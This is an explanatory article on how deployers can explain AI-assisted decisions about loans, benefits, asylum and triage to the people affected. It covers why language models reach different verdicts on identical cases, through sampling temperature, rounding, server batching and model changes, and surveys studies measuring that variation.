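# Explaining AI Decisions to the People They Affect When the Model's Outputs Vary

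## What does it mean to explain an AI decision to the person it affects?

Explaining an AI decision to someone means telling them how and why an AI system reached, or helped an organisation reach, a decision about them. These decisions are routine but have large consequences, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, or how their complaint is resolved. Organisations have long automated parts of this work with scoring models, which turn a form into a number. More recently they have started to use large language models, AI systems that produce text and can read a whole case file and write a verdict with reasons. The affected person (the applicant, claimant or customer) usually sees only one letter. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for the decision, controls the rest of the process.

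Public bodies also use AI in decisions about people. Nevada's employment agency has bought a Google tool that reviews the evidence in an unemployment appeal, checks it against state law and issues a ruling in about five minutes. A human referee must then approve the ruling. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, a fault the agency says it has fixed, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In Britain, the Home Office uses two generative tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search policy. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, found in October 2026 that claimants do not learn that a machine summarised their case. They are therefore in no position to ask for an explanation of the summary.

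### From a case file to a decision

A large language model is a generative model that builds its output piece by piece. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model starts again from the longer text. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) says that each generated word "becomes an input" when the model generates the next.

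To make a decision, the deployer's software first assembles a prompt, one long text that contains the instructions, the rules and the case. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used such a prompt for US consumers' complaints about financial firms. The prompt defined three remedies (no action, a non-monetary action and money) and stated how often firms had reported each in the past, roughly 66, 31 and 3 per cent of the time. Given a complaint, the model answered with a single label and nothing else.

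If the prompt asks for a written reason, the model produces it in the same loop, adding words that are each a likely continuation of the file, the rules and what it has already written, including the word "refused" if that came first. No step in the loop checks what made "refused" likely. Chance can also affect the choice of each word, which is one reason a second run (one complete execution of the system on one case) may end in a different decision.

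### Who decides and who explains

The language models in Priest's experiment made decisions without giving reasons. If a bank used models this way, the customer's explanation would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from staff or tests on the model.

In credit scoring, a statistical model often makes the decision and a language model only explains it. Many of the most accurate credit models combine large numbers of decision trees, and lenders add a tool such as SHAP, which divides an applicant's score among the inputs and returns a row of numbers. Loan officers and applicants don't read these numbers, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out, so a growing line of research uses language models to turn them into prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes between a language model acting as a "translator", which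 is given a ranking of the factors and has to preserve it, and one acting as an "autonomous explainer", which has to infer the ranking itself. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), language models explain refusals decided by written rules, including US federal eligibility rules for benefits, rather than by a statistical model.

The results can look very good. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to explain a credit model's refusal of a 48-month loan for 5,096 Deutsche marks. The letter opens with the applicant's likelihood of credit risk, 70 per cent against a threshold of 25 per cent. It then gives the strongest factor, the length of the loan (approved applicants averaged about 18 months), and a point that had slightly helped the applicant. It closes with advice to ask for a shorter and perhaps smaller loan next time.

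*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) presents LEXMA, a single language model trained both to decide mortgage applications and to explain each decision. Its predictions came close to those of strong tree-based models. Underwriters and prospective borrowers preferred its explanations to those of an untuned language model on criteria including clarity and trust.

Variation causes different problems depending on what makes the decision. If fixed rules or a conventional credit model decide, the refusal stays the same and only the letter can change from one run to the next. If the language model decides, a refusal can become an approval on another run. If it both decides and writes the letter, it can also refuse the same person twice on different grounds.

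Some deployments fit none of these descriptions neatly, because the model prepares material and a person decides. The Home Office tools work this way. Similarly, in the system that Magesh, Martin and colleagues built for unemployment claims in Colorado, described in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), language models suggest follow-up questions for the official handling the claim. The affected person then also needs to know how the official reached the decision, given what the model supplied. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) raises this complication for any model that only makes recommendations.

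### What the explanation is for

People affected by a decision mostly need an explanation so that they can act on it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed three aims for explanations: to help the affected person understand why the decision was made, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what to change to get a better result in future. Understanding the decision can reveal errors to contest, as when a loan applicant learns that the lender used last year's salary. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view in its draft guidance on automated decisions, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It says that a person refused a loan might need to know which data the lender processed, what period they covered and which risk factors the system identified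 before she could challenge the decision.

Contesting a decision and planning for the next one start from opposite assumptions. Recourse is a change the affected person can make that would reverse the decision, and someone who looks for it accepts that the decision was right. Someone who contests the decision thinks it may be wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, build their account on this difference and spell out what "wrong" can mean, with a lender as one example:

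- A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact the lender cares about, so that people who would repay get the loan. Nobody can observe this in advance.
- The lender therefore accepts some risk and sets a threshold, τ. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it approves exactly those applicants whose true probability of repaying, given their true characteristics, is above τ.
- The *actual decision* approves an applicant when the model's estimate of that probability, computed from the data the lender happens to hold, is above τ.

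A refusal can be wrong because the data are wrong, the estimate is wrong, or the lender overlooked a decisive fact. To contest it, the applicant needs evidence of one of these errors, which advice to borrow less does not provide.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that scholars have confused explaining why a decision happened with being able to challenge whether it was correct. It proposes a right for people to submit altered versions of their own case and see whether the outcome changes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* asks for information, which a letter could supply, that the person can use as a basis for demanding that the organisation revoke the decision.

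Recourse requires, among other things, a complete explanation. A claimant who is told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again, losing time and benefits. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* therefore recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions include every reason, or at least state that there is more than one.

How much people want an explanation depends on the decision. *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, published by WiredGov, gives the ICO's account of what citizens' juries said about this. For recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that they could challenge decisions, learn from them and check that they had been treated fairly. For healthcare, they cared more about whether the decision was accurate than about why the system had made it. They expected an explanation only where they would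 also expect one from a human.

Engineers and auditors want different things from an explanation than the affected person does. An engineer looking for faults may need the model's internal values or its behaviour over thousands of cases. An auditor asks whether the deployer was justified in using the system at all. If the system wrongly refuses 4 per cent of eligible applicants, that figure is useful to the auditor, but a refused applicant cannot tell from it whether her own refusal was wrong. This is why *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on the regulation of AI in the public sector, ties the quality of an explanation to the recipient's expertise and objectives.

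### Six types of explanation

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* to guide organisations that have to produce such explanations. Its core, *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations into six types. Each type covers both process, which is how the deployer designed and runs the system, and outcome, which is what happened in one case.

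| Type | Process side | Outcome side |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the deployer made sure it could extract and deliver reasons | Why this decision came out, in plain language, given the person's circumstances |
| Responsibility | Who built, manages and answers for the system | Whom to ask for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and how good they were | Which data went into this decision, and from which sources |
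| Fairness | What the deployer did to find and reduce bias | How the system treated similar people |
| Safety and performance | How the deployer measures accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Whether the system ran reliably in this case, and how uncertain its result was |
| Impact | How the deployer weighed the effects on people and society | What the decision means for this person, and what might have led to a better one |

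The ICO does not expect every letter to contain all six, and lets deployers choose according to the decision and the audience. The outcome column matters most to someone who has just received a refusal, but it is also harder to fill. A deployer can document its bias tests once and reuse the text for everybody, but it has to work out the rationale separately for each person.

The guidance appeared in May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year*), about two and a half years before ChatGPT. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code, and the ICO is reviewing it after a change in UK data law in June 2025. Its age shows most in how it defines an AI system. The ICO's *Definitions* page concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to map inputs to outputs. It lists the main outputs as predictions,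 recommendations and classifications, and does not include text that a system writes about its own decision.

The ICO's newer draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What is ADM?* (2026), still lists more consistent decisions among the benefits, on the ground that automation reduces the variability of human decision-makers. Human decisions do vary, and Magesh and colleagues use the phrase "benefits roulette" for US benefit programmes in which the outcome may depend more on who handles the claim than on its facts. A language model removes the differences between officials but can introduce random variation of its own.

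### Faithful, counterfactual and stable explanations

A faithful explanation states what actually produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. By that standard, borrowers' and underwriters' preference for LEXMA's explanations shows only that the explanations were plausible. Similarly, readers of the letter about the 48-month loan cannot tell whether the length of the loan really weighed most without comparing the letter with the credit model.

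*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) draws the same contrast for today's language models. It adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on indirect tests, which do not always agree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable and proposed grading explanations by how faithful they are instead.

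A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The lender can say this without describing how the model works internally, because the statement is about the applicant. But it assumes that the same facts always lead to the same decision.

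An explanation is stable if it stays the same when the deployer explains the same decision on the same case again. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls this property "consistency" and notes that few authors consider it explicitly. Stability is easy to achieve with an explanation that is nearly useless, such as a form letter that reads "you did not meet our criteria."

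### Ana's application

Ana, a hypothetical applicant, asks for a hardship grant, and a language model processes her file and refuses her. The deployer then runs the same file through the same system 100 times. The system refuses her 70 times and approves her 30 times, although her circumstances and the grant's rules stay the same. This is called non-determinism, which means that the same input can give different outputs on different runs. The share of runs that end in each possible decision, here 70% refusal and 30% approval, is the outcome distribution for her case.

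Ana's 70 per cent measures how often the system refuses her. It doesn't estimate her need or her eligibility. The 70 per cent in the loan letter was the credit model's estimate of the borrower's risk, and a second calculation from the same data would have given the same figure.

Much of the existing work on explaining decisions fits Ana's case badly. Freiesleben and colleagues define the actual decision as a function of the data, so each file should produce one decision, but Ana's file produces two. The ICO's fairness explanation would compare her with similar applicants, but the closest comparison is her own file, which the system approved on 30 runs.

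It is unclear what the deployer's letter to her should say. It could give the reasons the model wrote on the run that decided her case. If it left out the 30 approvals, every sentence might still be true, but if it mentioned them, she would reasonably ask why she does not have the money. Advice on what to change would also be odd, because the model approved her on 30 runs without any changes.

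## Why can a generative model decide the same case differently twice?

A model can decide Ana's case differently on a second run because the software picks words partly at random, because the computer's rounding depends on how busy it is, and because the model, documents and instructions used with her file change over time. Deployers can sometimes switch off the random picking, and engineers have recently found ways to control the rounding that take little extra computing. It is harder to keep the model, documents and instructions constant.

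### Picking words at random

Before each word, the model computes a raw score for every piece of text in its vocabulary. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words, and there are usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, n is the vocabulary size, and T is the temperature, which controls how likely the model is to choose a token other than the most probable one.

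Suppose the model answers Ana's application with a single word, and only two words have any real chance of being chosen. "Refuse" scores 2.00 and "approve" scores 1.15. At a temperature of 1, exp(2.00) is 7.39 and exp(1.15) is 3.16, so the probability of "refuse" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.16), or 70 per cent. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.70, the answer is "refuse"; otherwise it is "approve". Over 100 runs, this random draw alone would produce roughly the 70 refusals and 30 approvals that the deployer saw.

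The same two scores give different odds at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Refuse | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

Temperature never changes which token scores highest. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Ana would then be refused every time, as long as the scores stayed the same.

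Temperature can matter even more for unlikely outcomes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an invented customer-service system choosing its next action in a refund dispute. It can look up the order, pass the case to a human, ask a question or deny the request. For the same customer message and the same model scores, the probability of a denial is about 0.1 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9 per cent at a temperature of 2.

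If the model writes its reasons before its verdict, it makes hundreds of these draws, and each one changes the text it uses to compute later scores. Ana's 70 per cent would then be an average over many possible lines of reasoning. The model might be almost certain to refuse her after one opening sentence and almost certain to approve her after another. The draws can also change what the model looks up. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects records marked "active" on one run and those marked "active" or "pending" on another. The two queries differ by only a few tokens, but someone whose record is pending appears only in the second set of results.

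The software draws its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A fixed seed therefore makes even a sampled answer repeatable, provided everything else stays the same. On a rented model, other conditions may change. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, warns developers who set a seed that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

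Deployers that rent the newest models often can't turn the temperature down either. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0 because lower values could cause looping or worse performance. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards and plans to have later models return an error if a developer sends one. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says only that support for such settings differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, but a table that developers compiled on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists reasoning models as generally allowing none.

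As a substitute, Google advises developers to write explicit rules into the model's instructions. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* also suggests fixing the answer's format and the amount of reasoning. These steps can help, since a clear rule may widen the gap between the scores of "refuse" and "approve", making the less likely word rarer. But even if the format permits only those two words, the software still draws one of them at random. A deployer that wants greedy decoding may have to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on computers it controls.

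### Rounding and server load

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, even though it removes the random draw and so should give only one. Anthropic tells developers who used a temperature of zero to get the same output each time that the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs".

The reason starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Imagine a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

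- (1000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1004, which the machine rounds to 1000. It adds 4, rounds again, and ends with 1000.
- 1000 + (4 + 4): the first sum is 8. The total is 1008, which the machine rounds to 1010.

On a computer, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are equal in mathematics. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. He also shuffled eight numbers that should add up to zero 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

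A language model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions like these, so the order of addition affects their last digits. A common explanation for why the order changes is that graphics processors (GPUs) split the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable sequence. He found this explanation inadequate. He ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, and he points out that the calculation behind a model's scores normally uses no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. He traced the variation to the way servers group requests:

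1. A server handles requests that arrive close together as one batch, because this is faster.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server at that moment.
3. With a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and then add the partial totals.
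4. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and shifts the scores slightly.
5. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one is ahead. The model continues from a different word, and the rest of the text can go elsewhere.

The answer to Ana's application could therefore depend on whether the server was quiet or busy when her file arrived. Nothing from other people's files leaks into hers, but their presence changes the arithmetic. *Detent* (2026) identifies several settings that current server software selects according to the batch, including how many parts it splits a request's attention calculation into. (Attention is the step in which the model combines information from different places in the text.)

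To see how large the effect could be, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

He then replaced the server's routines for these calculations with "batch-invariant" ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, since he changed only the routines. It is weaker evidence that decisions change, because both versions of the birthplace are correct, and a model that answers with one label has far fewer chances to diverge than this one, which wrote 1,000 tokens per text.

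The first version of the fix was slow. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the server produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with its normal routines and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. After He improved the attention routine, it took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than normal. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that this approach slows every request on the server to provide a guarantee that only some of them need. Its alternative generates text at normal speed, periodically recomputes recent tokens in a fixed way, and goes back if the results differ.

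Other engineers keep the fast routines but always give them a batch of the same shape, filling empty places if necessary. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) both take this approach. In tests on two Qwen3 models, *BlockLock* increased response time by 5.4 to 6.9 per cent, while batch-invariant routines more than doubled it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact reproducibility "a *tractable engineering problem*", and these results support that. A bank or benefits agency that runs its own model can no longer say that repeatable outputs are technically infeasible. One that rents a model depends on the provider to make the change.

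### Why long reasoning makes it worse

The size of the rounding errors depends on how many digits the computer keeps. Many deployed models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which saves memory but stores 1.00012 as 1. The older 32-bit format, FP32, keeps far more digits.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, running four small open-weight models on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding, under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The worst affected was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of two reasoning models tested, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. On 30 competition problems in BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32 both figures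 fell to zero. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90 per cent of its answers diverged at some point in BF16, against 2.2 per cent in FP32.

The models that didn't reason at length varied much less. On the same 30 problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16. A single answer changes the accuracy by more than 3 points, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The difference in answer length, about 200 tokens for Qwen2.5 against about 9,000 for the reasoning model, is harder to dismiss.

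Yuan and colleagues also show how two runs on the same question diverged. In one run, the most probable next word was "know", at 49.75 per cent, ahead of "have" at 43.91. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so a lead of 0.01 percentage points was enough to make the answers diverge. FP32 prevents most of these reversals but doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, the team built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

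Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined token probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran each test question 50 times per setting, each time in a batch with other randomly chosen questions, and recorded how much each candidate token's probability changed. The changes were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The pattern was the same for four models from different companies and on four types of GPU.

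The softmax formula explains the pattern. At a temperature of 1, when only two tokens matter, the probability of the first is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between their scores. A small change Δd in the gap moves the probability by roughly p(1 − p)Δd, which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs the scores by similar amounts everywhere, so it changes the probabilities more in close calls than in clear ones. If rounding widened the gap in Ana's case from 0.85 to 0.95, her probability of refusal would rise from 70 to 72 per cent. The same shift would add only about a hundredth of a percentage point for an applicant whose probability of refusal was already 99.9 per cent.

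At ordinary temperatures, rounding matters much less to Ana than the random draw does. Rounding might change her chance of approval from 30 to 28 per cent, but the draw could go either way in both cases. At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so only rounding can change the result. If the model answers in one word, rounding would have to close the gap of 0.85 between her two scores to get her approved. That is unlikely, so she would probably get the same refusal every time. An applicant whose two scores were almost equal could still get either answer.

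If the model first writes several pages of reasoning about Ana's circumstances, that protection weakens. Somewhere in them, two words will probably be almost equally likely, and picking one over the other can lead to a different conclusion. This fits what Yuan and colleagues found about reasoning models. It matters more now than when they ran their tests, because developers can't turn the reasoning off on some current models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

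Both teams tested models of at most 12 billion parameters, on exam-style questions and programming tasks rather than decisions about people. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones. A deployer therefore can't assume that a quieter or busier server will give more consistent outputs, and has to test its own system.

### What changes around the model

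Even perfect control over sampling and rounding guarantees only that the same model gives the same output for the same input. In a working system, the model or the input may have changed by Ana's second run.

Providers replace and adjust their models, sometimes without changing the name. In OpenAI's *Model guidance*, for example, "gpt-5.6" is an alias that OpenAI routes to a specific model, gpt-5.6-sol, so OpenAI chooses which model a deployer using the alias gets. Microsoft attaches a "system fingerprint" to responses so that developers can notice when something behind the service has changed, but this helps only if the deployer records the fingerprint.

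Default settings also change. Anthropic's Claude models have a setting called effort, which controls how much they reason. The default was high on Claude Opus 5 and is medium on Claude Opus 5.5. An agency that relied on the default and updated only the model's name in its software would also change how much reasoning went into each claim, perhaps without noticing. A deployer can also choose to have Anthropic automatically retry a request on another model if a safety filter blocks it. Two similar claims could then go to different models because one mentioned something that triggered the filter.

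**The documents and tools.** Many systems search a database or policy manual and add what they find to the prompt. If someone has updated the manual since Ana's first run, or the search returns another paragraph, the model gets a different prompt. The prompt can also change if an income check times out on one run and works on the next. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't keep a database record fixed or prevent a tool from failing. Runs can also differ because of the software around the model, which may reject an answer in the wrong format and ask again, or send the case to a human after a second failure.

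Some of these changes are legitimate. If Ana's rent has risen, the system should use the new figure, and a different decision isn't evidence of randomness. But from the outside, she can't tell whether the decision changed because of a new fact, a failed search, or random sampling.

The wording and order of the prompt can change the decision because the model computes its scores from the whole text, including parts irrelevant to eligibility. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a three-word request, "refund order please", and made-up numbers. In one attention calculation, the position of the last word draws 31 per cent of its information from "refund", 44 per cent from "order" and 25 per cent from "please". A real model repeats such calculations many times and may learn to give politeness little influence on the result, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this.

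The deployer's instructions have the same kind of influence. When OpenAI removed repetition and simplified the instructions in some internal tests of coding systems, scores rose by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. OpenAI cautions that results will vary, and findings from coding may not apply to benefits decisions. Still, it would be risky to assume that tidying the instructions for a benefits system, or moving the applicant's letter above the rules, would leave every decision unchanged.

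### Repeatable and consistent decisions

A system is *repeatable* if the same input under the same conditions always gives the same output. It is *consistent* if it gives similar answers to similar cases, for example to two applicants with the same income, rent and savings who describe their finances in different words. Batch-invariant routines, greedy decoding and fixed seeds make a system more repeatable, but they aren't designed to make it consistent.

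A program can always give the same answer to the same application and still treat applicants in identical circumstances differently. Suppose a simple program counts the letters in an application and refuses it if the total is odd. Ana could submit the same application a thousand times and get the same answer, but another applicant with identical circumstances and a name one letter longer would get the opposite answer.

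Fixing the seed of a language model can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of a one-word decision, "refuse" had a probability of 70 per cent. If the seed leads to a draw of 0.52, the system refuses Ana on every run, and if it leads to a draw of 0.83, the system approves her on every run. An auditor could reproduce either decision exactly, but her grant would still depend on a number that an engineer typed into a settings file.

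Conversely, a system may write a different letter on each run and still approve everyone whose facts meet the rules. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise organisations to separate variation in wording from variation in what the system does. Ana has much more reason to care whether someone in her position gets the money than whether her letter says "unfortunately" or "we regret".

Repeatability can even hide how close a decision was. At a temperature of zero, Ana's 70 per cent chance of refusal becomes 100 refusals out of 100, the same result as for an applicant whom the model refuses with 99.9 per cent probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* suggests reading the token probabilities from a single run as a partial remedy. This works best when the verdict is one word and the provider discloses the probabilities, and less well when the close call came much earlier, in the reasoning.

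*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, claiming that variation across runs is central to how these models work. That is a reason to run a model many times when testing it, but it doesn't justify letting a single output decide whether someone can pay her rent. A deployer can sample widely in tests and still keep the live system repeatable.

Repeatability does help Ana in practice, because an investigator can replay her case and confirm that the system produced the refusal from her file, provided the deployer kept the model version, the prompt and every retrieved document. It also makes controlled tests easier, because if someone changes one fact and the answer changes, chance can't be the cause.

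But a replay doesn't identify what in the file mattered. Suppose Ana wrote "I get by with my sister's help", and the model would have approved her if she had written "my sister helps me get by". A fully repeatable system would refuse her original letter every time, so the deployer could reproduce the refusal word for word in front of a tribunal without showing that her phrasing had made the difference.

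## How often does the decision change?

How often the decision changes varies widely across published tests, from about one run in a thousand for a strong model to 13 cases out of 32 for a small one. The results differ partly because the models and tasks differ, and partly because researchers count different things. An average is also a poor guide to any one person's chances, because most people would get the same decision every time, while a few, usually borderline cases, would have a nearly even chance of either decision.

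### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest tested whether rewording alone changes decisions, as it might have with Ana's sentence about her sister. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote 1,000 complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers who differed in age, education, social class and home area. Priest told them to keep every fact. Each model then chose remedies for its own rewrites, and a third system, Jev, chose remedies for both sets of rewrites. Jev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option and writes no text.

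GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8 per cent of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3 per cent, and Jev 2.6 to 3.3 per cent. Across all 36 versions, GPT-4o-mini awarded money to some and refused it to others for 14.6 per cent of complaints, GPT-5-mini for 22.9 per cent, and Jev for 10 to 12.6 per cent.

Such a change could come from the supposed writer's style, the exact wording, the order of the remedies in the prompt, or chance. Priest separated these causes using Jev, whose probabilities reveal shifts too small to change a decision. The table shows how much probability moved, on average, from one remedy to another.

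| What differed between the two scorings | Probability that moved |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the same text, scored twice | 2.1% |
| The remedies, listed in reverse order | 5.8% |
| The rewriting model, with the style kept the same | 9.1% |
| The rewriting model and the style | 9.2% |

Changing both the wording and the supposed writer had almost the same effect as changing the wording alone. In a fuller breakdown of Jev's probabilities of awarding money, style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites explained about 1.6 per cent of the variation between versions of the same complaint, while the choice of model that wrote the version explained 47 per cent.

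The rewrites may not have kept every fact, which would give the system a legitimate reason to decide differently. Two other models checked a sample and flagged important changes in 3.3 and 11.7 per cent of versions, though they rarely flagged the same ones. Leaving out the flagged versions reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement on those complaints only from 5.0 to 4.7 per cent. The systems did respond to the facts. When Priest added a documented bank error to a complaint, or recast the problem as the customer's own mistake, the decisions moved at least 49 times as far as they did for any difference in style.

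The experiment can't show which decisions were right, because nobody knows what remedy each complaint deserved. Language models also invented the writing styles, and real people may write differently. GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed its decision even when the wording stayed the same. When it was given identical texts on a later day, at a temperature of zero, it chose the same remedy 97.2 per cent of the time.

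### The same case, run again

Other researchers have rerun identical cases many times, so any differences in the output come only from the random draws, rounding and system changes described earlier. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scoring CVs against job advertisements. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) used invented cases on credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. Two studies covered medical triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) used notes like those a telephone nurse takes, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six public chatbots on written cases.

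| Study | Model | Cases | Runs per case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ul Haq and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 572 | 7 | 1.7% of "fit" or "not fit" labels differed from the CV's usual label |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 572 | 7 | 5.6% of labels differed |
| *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* | Claude Opus 5 | 32 | 30 | 1 run in 960 differed from the case's usual decision |
| *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* | Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 5 | 13 of 32 cases got mixed decisions |
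| Janiszewski and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 10 | 20% of cases got mixed decisions |
| Cai and colleagues | Six chatbots | 50 | 3 | 4% to 22% of cases got mixed decisions, depending on the chatbot |

These results aren't directly comparable. Some are the share of runs that went against the usual decision, and others are the share of cases that got more than one decision. The share of cases can't fall as runs are added, so 22 per cent after three runs is a worse result than 20 per cent after ten.

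In hiring, small changes in scores had large effects on who made the shortlist. Ul Haq and colleagues took the five CVs with the highest average scores for each job and checked how many made the top five on each run. On an average run, 18 per cent of them fell out of the top five with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 per cent with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Ties at the cut-off caused some of this. But a shortlist has a fixed number of places, so an applicant can lose her place because a rival scored higher than usual on that run.

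The credit results for Claude Opus 5 are reassuring, with two reservations. First, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* ran the model with reasoning switched off, and long reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge. Second, the one run that differed turned a clear credit approval into a referral to a human and gave a plausible reason about a single late debt. A customer given that reason would have had no cause to suspect chance. *MortarBench* (2026) tested seven models on questions that arise in processing mortgages, not on loan approvals. A model that had answered one version of a question correctly got a second version wrong between 7 and 29 per cent of the time.

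In triage, a single unlucky run could be dangerous. Cai and colleagues' 50 cases included 25 emergencies. In three of these, at least one of Claude Opus 4.8's three answers did not send the patient to an emergency department. Janiszewski and colleagues found that access to web search raised the share of cases in which GPT-5.2 gave mixed answers from 20 to 26 per cent. The share fell to 6 per cent when the model only answered a medical guideline's questions and a fixed rule turned those answers into a decision. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three chatbots by asking each the same 30 questions twice. The two answers differed seriously on urgency for one question with ChatGPT, two with Gemini and four with Doubao.

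The evidence on benefits and asylum is thinner. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) used real assessments of people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis and asked models which of two households should get priority. The resulting rankings were "extremely inconsistent" between runs of the same model. The study compared only about 40 per cent of the possible pairs, chosen at random, so some of the inconsistency may come from which pairs were chosen. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found a different problem in decisions on disability certificates. How often the models granted support had no significant relation to their estimates of how well the person could function, and the same was true of human experts.

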